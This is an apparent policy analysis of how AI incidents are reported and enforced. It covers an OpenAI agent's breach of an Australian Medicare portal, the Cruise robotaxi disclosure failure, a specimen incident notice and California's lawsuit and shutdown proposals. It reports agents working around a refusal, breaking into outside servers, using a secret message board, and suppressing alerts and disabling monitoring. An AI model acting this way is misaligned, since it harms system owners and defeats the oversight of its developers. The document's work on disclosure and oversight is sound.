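On Saturday 19 September someone in the minister's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in how AI models behave. He replied that it hadn't, because the first priority had been to verify and contain the breach. The staff member suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A cyber security team had treated the breach as a cyber security problem, much as OpenAI's responders had in July when they found their own package server taken over. Neither team had a rule for referring cases of AI misbehaviour to people who study it.

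The national audit office, ANAO, had already examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents and warned it about its procedures, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. ANAO reported that 82% of the main government bodies assessed themselves as having an incident response plan, but a body can have such a plan for years without deciding how often staff should check the inbox.

### The Australian office and the security team in San Francisco

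The Signals Directorate wanted more detail and contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September. The next day it helped schedule a call with the security team in San Francisco for 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered a briefing. Before the call, Services Australia had several discussions with OpenAI on 19 September.

The time difference made the call harder to arrange, but it doesn't explain a five-day wait. San Francisco is 17 hours behind Canberra in September, so normal office hours in the two cities overlap for about an hour a day. Officials could have used that hour the next morning, and people responding to a break-in don't have to keep to office hours.

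The delay is consistent with an office that could pass on questions but not answer them. The security team held the results of the log review, and an employee in Sydney can't explain what an agent did without them. She also can't safely confirm a breach to a government without her employer's authorisation to discuss it.

The hearing didn't clear this up. In Information Age's account, Kwon doesn't say when the Australian staff learned of the breach, whether anyone asked them how to reach the government, or whether they could have notified it without approval from the United States. OpenAI sent Kwon from the United States to answer for the company, but that is normal after a serious failure and is little evidence of what its local managers were allowed to do.

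Even an office with no technical staff could have saved several days. Its employees probably knew which officials to call, and they were awake when those officials were at work. They could have found out on 10 September that the email was unread if headquarters had simply told them about the breach before sending it.

Australian officials also had little control over what OpenAI would publish. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff read news reports about OpenAI's new framework for disclosing misalignment and asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach would be made public under it. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity could no longer expose it to attack, though other systems with similar code might have been at risk. The government also wanted time to prepare its own announcement.

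### If the Californian, European or New York deadlines had applied

Each deadline in the table is counted from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach. Each applies only if the breach was reportable under that law.

| Rule | Report due | Days from the due date to OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 |
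| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, and probably also the standard its competitor Anthropic described at the hearing. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company would notify Australian authorities of misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner".

The breach fell below California's reporting threshold and probably New York's. OpenAI told Australians that the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, which would have helped the company claim the EU's exemption for testing.

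Even a report filed on time would have gone to a regulator rather than the server's owner. If OpenAI had written to California's emergency office on 27 August, the portal would have stayed open until someone there thought to call the Australian government. Australia needed a deadline for notifying the server's owner.

### Which change would have saved the most time

The portal went offline 88 days after the breach. Each estimate below changes one step and keeps the actual duration of every other step.

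| Change | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Services Australia detects the intrusion and shuts the portal on the same day | Up to 88 days |
| OpenAI detects the intrusion on the same day | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI sends its email within a day of recording the breach | At least 28 days |
| Services Australia shuts the portal as soon as it finds the email | About 4 days |
| Services Australia starts validation on Friday night | Up to 3 days |
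| Services Australia reads the email when it arrives | 35 hours 30 minutes |

Services Australia would have saved the most time by detecting the breach itself, but this was the least likely, because the agency would have had to notice a few unusual requests to an old public website at four in the morning. OpenAI was better placed to detect it because it had a record of the agent's actions, including the refusal that the agent then worked around. The most useful realistic change would have been for OpenAI to monitor its agents as they ran.

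Same-day detection would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had then told someone. With the same 29-day wait, the email would have arrived in mid-July. Prompt notice after the August discovery would have saved less time, but it would have required no new technology or extra staff. That is also the only large time saving a reporting deadline could have produced, since the deadline starts to run only when the developer knows about the incident.

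As far as anyone has reported, the agent did no further damage during those weeks, but someone else could have found the same vulnerability. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. If attackers are anywhere near that fast, the agency's five days were also too long, even though they were a small part of the total.

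### OpenAI's promises and the government's review

OpenAI apologised to Australians on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A week later, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would immediately notify the relevant parties of a breach, send regular updates, and use all the right channels so that several parts of a government hear of an incident. The company was extending its review of agent tests back to November 2025 and adding monitoring during the training of new models.

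These promises address the right failures, but "immediately" is as open to argument as California's "discovers". In this case, the choice of starting point could have made a four-week difference. The Australian task force would speed up a future warning only if its members can see the security team's findings and can call the government without approval from San Francisco.

On 24 September the government announced its own taskforce to carry out an "urgent and immediate review", Information Age reported. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the work with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and other bodies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to clarify when agencies must report and escalate vulnerabilities and cyber incidents, because Services Australia took four days to tell the Signals Directorate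 about the breach. Another is only to "consider" mandatory reporting by AI companies, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports this as a firm decision.

The government has not published the review's findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The ministers' joint statement called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", while Marles said the report made clear that Australia's cyber security agencies were among the best in the world. Outsiders can't check whether the report supports that praise. Services Australia also helped conduct the review, even though its own staff had left the warning unread for a day and a half.

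## Giving regulators a true account while the facts are changing

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted more facts, and the account it then gave was still incomplete. A warning is most useful in the first hours, when the incident can still be contained. But the company knows little then, and some of what it believes will turn out to be wrong.

A company can report early and still be truthful if it says how sure it is of each statement and corrects any that turn out to be wrong. Cruise, a robotaxi company, failed to do this after a serious crash in 2023, even though its staff knew the most important fact within hours.

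### Known, inferred and unknown

A good first report separates facts from guesses. For example, a company may know from a log that an agent signed in to a server at 04:10. If the server's password also appears in a public file, the company may infer that the agent found it there, but that could be wrong. The report should also list the important questions that nobody can answer yet, so that the regulator doesn't mistake silence for good news.

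Words like "likely" mean different things to different readers. US intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. A developer could include the same scale on its reporting form. The percentages would be rough, but a regulator could tell a hunch from a near certainty.

"We have found no evidence" is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how thoroughly the company has searched. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent read patients' records, and that if it did, a full search of the logs would have a 90% chance of finding traces. If a full search finds nothing, the chance that the agent read the records falls to about 4%. If staff have searched only a tenth of the logs, with a 9% chance of finding any traces, it falls only to about 28%. The company could truthfully write the same sentence in both cases,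 so it should also state how much of the logs it has searched.

Each notice should have a number and a time. A correction should quote the wrong statement, replace it, give the time the company learned of the mistake, and go to everyone who received the original. California's AI act makes amended reports optional, so a developer there would have to adopt these rules itself.

### What Cruise's staff knew by the next morning

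At about 9.29pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over the woman, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

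A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled after the impact. At 3.45am an engineer told the company's crisis channel, which then had 77 members, that the car had moved again after hitting the woman. A colleague asked whether she had been underneath it, and he replied, "I believe so". Staff discussed this at a 6am meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6.45am.

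By then Cruise also had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. It had been ready since 2.14am, but the system didn't notify anyone until 6.28am, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

Nobody yet knew exactly why the car had moved. Engineering consultants explained the cause in a report dated 12 December, 71 days after the crash. The car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. An error in its map also led it to conclude that it wasn't already in an acceptable place to stop.

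Cruise could have written a truthful first report by mid-morning without that explanation: "After hitting the woman, our car drove one or two car lengths with her underneath. We think it was trying to pull over. We don't yet know why it did so with a person there." The first sentence states a known fact, the second an inference, and the third an unknown.

### A video that was supposed to speak for itself

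Cruise arranged to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) at 10.30am. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel thought the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". Staff prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

The engineer who played the video had a poor internet connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two people recalled that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Soon afterwards, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

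The engineer may have made matters worse when, discussing the rescue, he remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel thought he probably meant that the car had to stay still while firefighters freed the woman. But an official who hadn't seen the end of the video could have concluded that the car had never moved with her underneath.

Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, at 11.30am. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended believed they had played the full version, though one shared the DMV's recollection. An examination of the engineer's computer couldn't settle the question. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, but that connection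 problems might well have hidden the dragging. All sides agree that nobody from Cruise described the dragging to the DMV.

The table shows when each authority received the information from Cruise.

| Authority | First briefing, 3 October | When Cruise clearly showed or described the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video that kept cutting out | Full video the same afternoon, written description on 3 November |
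| DMV | Disputed | Full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call that didn't mention the dragging | Full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Full video, with no technical problems | At the briefing |

At the city's briefing, officials noticed the second movement, had the video replayed several times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff said yes. This supports their claim that they weren't trying to hide the video. It also shows that what officials learned from the video depended heavily on the internet connection and how closely they watched.

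Technical language can hide a fact even from a reader who has the whole document. In its written answer to the CPUC, Cruise said that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by pulling out of the lane, without mentioning that a person was under the car. The attached video showed this, but an official who read only the text would have thought the car had parked itself safely.

The omission also kept regulators out of a decision about containment. Early that afternoon, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, and the driverless service continued in California for three more weeks. They may have had good reasons, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the DMV could have considered the same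 question on 3 October if it had known that the car had dragged someone.

### How the omission got into two written reports

NHTSA's crash-reporting order already allowed for changing facts. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a company had to report a crash like this within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again the following month if it received material new information. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash.

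A paralegal drafted the one-day report and later said he hadn't known about the dragging. Cruise's policy required two people to approve his draft, and one of them was the deputy general counsel who had discussed the "biggest issue" that morning. Colleagues edited the wording, for example by changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2.37pm, about an hour after it sent NHTSA the full video.

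The ten-day report failed because of a more ordinary misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no medical news. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. No lawyer checked, because the paralegal had the authority to decide this alone. Quinn Emanuel dates the ten-day report to 10 October and NHTSA dates it to 11 October.

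A company should ask whether it knows anything important that its last report left out or got wrong. At Cruise, answering that question would have required someone to compare the report with the engineers' analysis. "Is there anything new?" was the wrong test because, by 10 October, the dragging was no longer new to people at Cruise but was still missing from the official record.

Cruise made the same mistake with the press. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact, which they believed at the time. After the 6.45am meeting, leaders knew the car had moved again but stuck with the published statement, partly because they feared that editing it would hurt their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, and the uncorrected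 statement damaged Cruise's credibility far more than a correction would have.

### From the suspension to the end of the robotaxis

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023. The suspensions took effect immediately and, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), had no set end date. In its order on the driverless service, the DMV gave two reasons: the cars weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement.

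Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars to update their software. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | The CPUC approves a $112,500 penalty, after Cruise had offered $75,000 |
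| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA signs a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty, which it announces four days later |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| 10 December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding the robotaxi business |

The consent order also required Cruise to produce a plan for better reporting and to report regularly on its operations for at least two years. Cruise had filed incomplete reports on earlier crashes too. When it reviewed its older reports, it amended four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

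Cruise also faced a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise resolved the charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps to agreed terms. The agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024).

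Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm relied heavily on staff's attempts to play the full video, whereas the criminal charge concerned a written record that left out the dragging. Staff could have tried to play the video in good faith while the company filed a false report. A company may also make an admission to avoid a trial, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a verdict. But Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies under investigation, and some employees had reportedly said after the DMV briefing that they were lucky nobody had asked about the movement.

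The three penalties add up to $2,112,500, which is tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did much more harm. The DMV might have suspended them over the dragging even if Cruise had been completely open, because the safety of the cars was a separate reason for suspension. GM attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand the service in a competitive market. The reporting failure probably hastened the end of the business, but it's impossible to know whether candour would have saved it.

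### Problems of authority and problems of candour

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed regulators and the public. Some of these failures were about who was in charge, and others about how willing people were to volunteer bad news.

| What went wrong | Type of problem |
|---|---|
| Nobody took responsibility for the briefings as a whole, and different staff attended each one | Authority |
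| A paralegal could decide alone that a report needed no update | Authority |
| Leaders disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash | Authority |
| Staff played a video and waited for questions | Candour |
| Some staff saw officials as adversaries | Candour |
| Staff kept giving reporters a statement that leaders knew was wrong | Candour |
| Lawyers interpreted the reporting form too narrowly | Both |

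Clearer authority would probably have fixed the ten-day report, because a lawyer responsible for it would have noticed what was missing. It might not have fixed the briefings, because the people preparing to brief NHTSA included a senior lawyer who understood the problem, and they could have described the dragging without anyone's permission.

The hostility arose understandably, after early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and didn't mention the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege", and correcting this story became the leadership's main concern. Their correction was true, but once they knew what their own car had done next, it was misleading to leave that out. An AI developer could make the same mistake by insisting that its agent stole no patient records without mentioning that the agent took over the server.

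Dan Luu, a software engineer, says that the behaviour the report condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If he is right, honest staff may still brief a regulator badly, so AI developers need to have them practise. Someone at each briefing should be responsible for stating the worst known fact aloud.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise have both a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every accident report, and that it file amended reports promptly as it learned more. Requiring two approvals is sensible for a full report, but it shouldn't delay a short first warning from the engineer on duty.

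### How crash reporting has changed

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025. Since 16 June of that year, companies have had five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, and they no longer have to send the ten-day update. The changes reduce paperwork and give staff time to write a more accurate first report.

The change wouldn't have solved the problem at Cruise, which knew about the dragging before its first briefing. A five-day deadline would have fallen on about 7 October, the day after the Forbes article. The extra time could also delay containment if the same fault affects hundreds of other cars. A short notice on the first day and a full report on the fifth would have allowed both early containment and time to establish the facts.

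California has started to collect information from more sources. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV also receives these notices. The state's new rules also require companies to report more data on events such as system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic. Outside accounts make omissions easier to spot, as in the Cruise case, where the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

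### A specimen first notice

The notice below is about a fictional developer whose agent broke into the systems of Marlow Freight, a fictional delivery company. An engineer could write the notice in about 20 minutes.

| Text of the notice | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| 1. Notice 1, sent 3 March, 14:20 UTC. Facts as of 13:50 UTC. | Readers can tell which notice is the latest and how old its facts are. |
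| 2. One of our AI agents entered Marlow Freight's route-planning system without permission. | The worst known fact comes first, in words that a non-specialist understands. |
| 3. Known from our logs: the agent was in the system from 09:12 to 11:40 UTC and changed 212 delivery routes. | The source lets the regulator judge how reliable the facts are, and Marlow can check them against its own logs. |
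| 4. Known: we stopped this agent at 11:40 UTC. Forty others with the same tools were still running at 13:50. We are pausing them now. | The developer would rather leave this out, but the regulator needs it to judge whether the danger is over. |
| 5. Inferred, likely (55–80%): the agent used a password from a public file. | Marlow can change the password at once, but nobody should repeat the explanation as fact. |
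| 6. Unknown: whether the agent copied customer data, and whether any delayed parcel contained medicine. We have searched a tenth of our logs and found no copying so far. | The reader can see how little the search has ruled out. |
| 7. We reached Marlow's security manager by phone at 12:30 UTC. | An unread email wouldn't count as a warning. |
| 8. We recommend that other users of the same planning software check for unfamiliar logins since 09:00 UTC today. | The regulator can pass this on without waiting for the cause. |
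| 9. Call our duty incident lead at any hour, on the number below. She may answer technical questions without further approval. | The regulator gets a contact who has both the information and the authority to share it. |
| 10. We will send the next update by 20:00 UTC today, even if nothing has changed. | A fixed time prevents a silence that readers might take for good news. |

If the developer later finds more changed routes, it could send this correction to everyone who received the first notice: "Notice 2, sent 3 March, 18:05 UTC. Line 3 of Notice 1 listed 212 changed routes. The correct number is 1,212. We learned this at 17:40 UTC, when we found a second log file."

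## What governments may order once they are told

A government that receives an incident report may still be unable to question the developer, fine it or stop its model. Each of these actions requires its own power, separate from the power to receive reports. Most governments have split these powers between several bodies or have not granted some of them.

The table shows who could use each power against a frontier developer in November 2026, or from 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois. Where a place has no law specific to frontier AI, it lists the closest general power.

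| Jurisdiction | Receive a report | Demand information | Punish | Stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | Attorney General, by subpoena | Courts, if the Attorney General sues | Courts only |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | Courts, if the Attorney General sues | Courts only |
| Illinois | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Attorney General | Courts, if the Attorney General sues | Courts only |
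| EU | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission, but only on the EU market |
| US federal government | Nobody in general | Federal Trade Commission and Congress | Courts | Courts; no emergency power written for AI |
| UK | Data protection regulator, if personal data is involved | Same | Same | Same, but only the use of personal data |
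| Australia | Privacy regulator, for serious breaches of personal data | Same | Courts, if the privacy regulator sues | Nobody directly; ministers can order infrastructure owners to protect themselves |

A general law can stop an AI service quickly if it covers the case. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The UK's data protection regulator has a similar power. But an AI agent that breaks into a factory's control system may not process personal data, in which case neither regulator could act. The UK's AI Security Institute has staff who understand such agents, but it tests models by agreement with developers and can't order them to do anything.

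Australia's strongest existing power applies to the target of an attack. Under its critical infrastructure law, the government can direct the owner of a power grid or a hospital to act after a serious cyber incident, and as a last resort the Australian Signals Directorate can step in. Ministers could therefore have a network in Sydney disconnected while the AI agent attacking it kept running in the United States.

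### What Cal OES can do with a report

*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a Cal OES web page about the state's cyber security unit, links to the confidential portal where developers and members of the public file reports. The unit's analysts should be good at helping a victim contain a break-in. Under the frontier AI act, Cal OES can review a report and pass it on, but the act's reporting section doesn't let it demand logs from the developer, test a model or order a shutdown.

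Suppose a developer tells Cal OES that its agent is running out of control in a hospital's network. The duty officer can call the hospital, the police and the Governor's office. She can also ask the developer to switch the agent off, but if it refuses because it wants to watch what the agent does next, she has no authority to order it to. The Attorney General's lawyers could ask a judge for an emergency order, which can take as little as a day, but most of the evidence they'd need is in the developer's logs.

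The legislature wanted these reports to help the government respond to dangerous capabilities, but the act leaves the response to other laws.

California has stopped a dangerous automated system without going to court first. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, with immediate effect. It could do this because nobody may run driverless cars on Californian roads without a permit. A company doesn't need a permit to train a frontier model, so Cal OES has no permit to suspend.

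The state can still punish a developer afterwards, but Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the act's penalties were relatively weak even compared with the EU's (Fortune, 2025).

### How the EU can move from questions to a withdrawal

The European Commission has been able to use all four powers since 2 August 2026, mostly through the AI Office. The AI Act sets out the steps for general-purpose models in Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101:

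1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which officials and the developer discuss the problem.
2. The Commission requests documents or other information. It has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
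4. The Commission can request that the developer comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To require risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer may offer its own commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
5. The Commission can fine the developer, after sending its preliminary findings and hearing the developer's reply. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

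The act calls the measures in the fourth step "requests", but in practice they are orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. It can also fine a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

By late November 2026 the Commission had reportedly sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the second step, and it had probably gone no further. No evaluation, withdrawal or fine under these articles had become public.

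This procedure suits a persistent flaw in a model that has been on sale for months, but it is poorly suited to an emergency. Even if the Commission sets a short deadline for answers, it needs time to read them, and the developer may dispute each step. An AI agent that was attacking hospitals would probably finish before the evaluation started.

The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall models also concern the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack had never been on any market. The Commission could try to require risk reduction, but OpenAI would probably argue that the act exempts testing. Even if the Commission took a model off the market in France, the developer could keep running it in Texas, and an agent in Texas can attack a French hospital as easily as an American one.

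The EU's advantage over California is that the body asking the questions can also punish those who answer badly. In California, an official has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena that goes unanswered.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Around the start of October, he served OpenAI with a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He had also told an industry conference that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

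On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

California's complaint against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. For this claim, the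 state must show that the possible harm outweighs the social value of the testing.

Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI's record supports part of this, since some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet and use a secret message board weeks earlier. But the people running incident response didn't know about the board, so the company could argue that it didn't foresee the attack. The state might answer that a company is responsible for what its employees know.

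The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of what California's AI act allows for a single missed report. If it instead counted one violation for each misled customer, a million customers would mean penalties of $2.5 billion for each defendant. Californian courts have counted violations by victim in some consumer cases, so the claim about misleading statements may lead to far larger penalties than the claim about break-ins.

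The most valuable result for public safety would be a court order about testing. A judge could, for instance, require OpenAI to monitor all agents with internet access, and could punish the company for disobeying. An ordinary trial could take years, but the state can ask for a temporary order sooner.

### The 80 incidents and the unanswered questions

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

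Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known "incidents", a word that may cover quite different events. An agent that edits a public wiki without permission and one that steals passwords might each count as a loss of control. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. By October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about incidents with misaligned agents. One loss of control can affect many organisations, so the events behind the two figures may largely overlap.

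Still, Bonta's questions produced a number that neither the reporting laws nor OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had. California's reporting duty mostly excludes incidents that injure nobody, but an official who can ask how many times something has happened doesn't first have to prove that each case was serious enough to report.

Bonta didn't get everything he asked for. NPR reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions".

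OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for disclosing misalignment.

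The stonewalling claim is hard for outsiders to judge because neither the questions nor the answers are public. The suit came only about six and a half weeks after the subpoena, while OpenAI was still searching its logs, so the company may not yet have had some of the answers. But it could count more than 80 losses of control for the state, so it could presumably have described each one.

Pusateri's point about other laboratories is true but doesn't answer the claims. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models might justify suing those companies too, but they don't help a court decide whether OpenAI tested its models carelessly.

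### No known claim about a missed report

Neither claim in the suit directly enforces the reporting duty in California's AI act. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on a violation of another law, so the state could in principle sue over a missed report, but no such allegation appears in published accounts of the complaint. This is consistent with state officials' view that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold.

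One fact in the complaint comes close to a reportable incident. The Associated Press reports that in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the deception category in California's act, but disabling a monitor may not involve deception. OpenAI may also have already filed a confidential report, which outsiders couldn't obtain.

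The suit also shows how a disclosure can be used against the company that made it, because the state relies partly on what OpenAI published under its voluntary policies. A lawyer at another developer might now advise against publishing anything similar. Suing only over incidents that a company hid would avoid this, but it would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. A better compromise is to reduce the penalty for incidents a company reports promptly and keep the full penalty for those that someone else has to discover.

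Other state officials have fewer means of getting answers. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A company that refuses a public demand suffers some embarrassment, but the demand, unlike a subpoena, can't lead to a court order.

### From a vetoed bill to a shutdown plan

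SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required frontier developers to build the capability to shut their models down. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to supervise them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

In September 2026, after the summer's attacks, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including possible independent monitors inside laboratories. The order also sped up two new laws on independent AI auditors, but it didn't require any company to install a shutoff.

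California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November. The state would set basic safety standards itself, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News.

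CalMatters lists several changes that would affect incidents directly:

- developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
- they would have to report more kinds of incident;
- they would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency;
- contractors and former employees would get the whistleblower protections that some current employees have.

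Developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report. The shorter ordinary deadline would help only if the wider class of incidents includes cases like Hugging Face. Otherwise, developers would just have less time to report events that rarely happen. An obvious change would be to count as an incident any loss of control that reaches an outsider's system, even if nobody is hurt.

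The shutdown plan would have to include procedures, agreed between developers and their cloud providers, for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to a model. Independent testers would regularly check whether these procedures work and whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to another server. These checks should also catch ordinary failures, such as an engineer's credentials no longer working.

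Whoever runs these tests would need to be willing to fail a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The agency therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that a developer could not drop an auditor for being too strict. The state would also license the auditors and could revoke a licence.

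### How an emergency order would work

The developer would have first responsibility for containing its own system. The state would step in when a serious danger arises and the developer can't or won't act, for example if a model threatens lives or is carrying out a major cyberattack.

To order a shutdown under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. The developer would have to comply immediately. It could then challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but the system would stay off until a judge decided otherwise.

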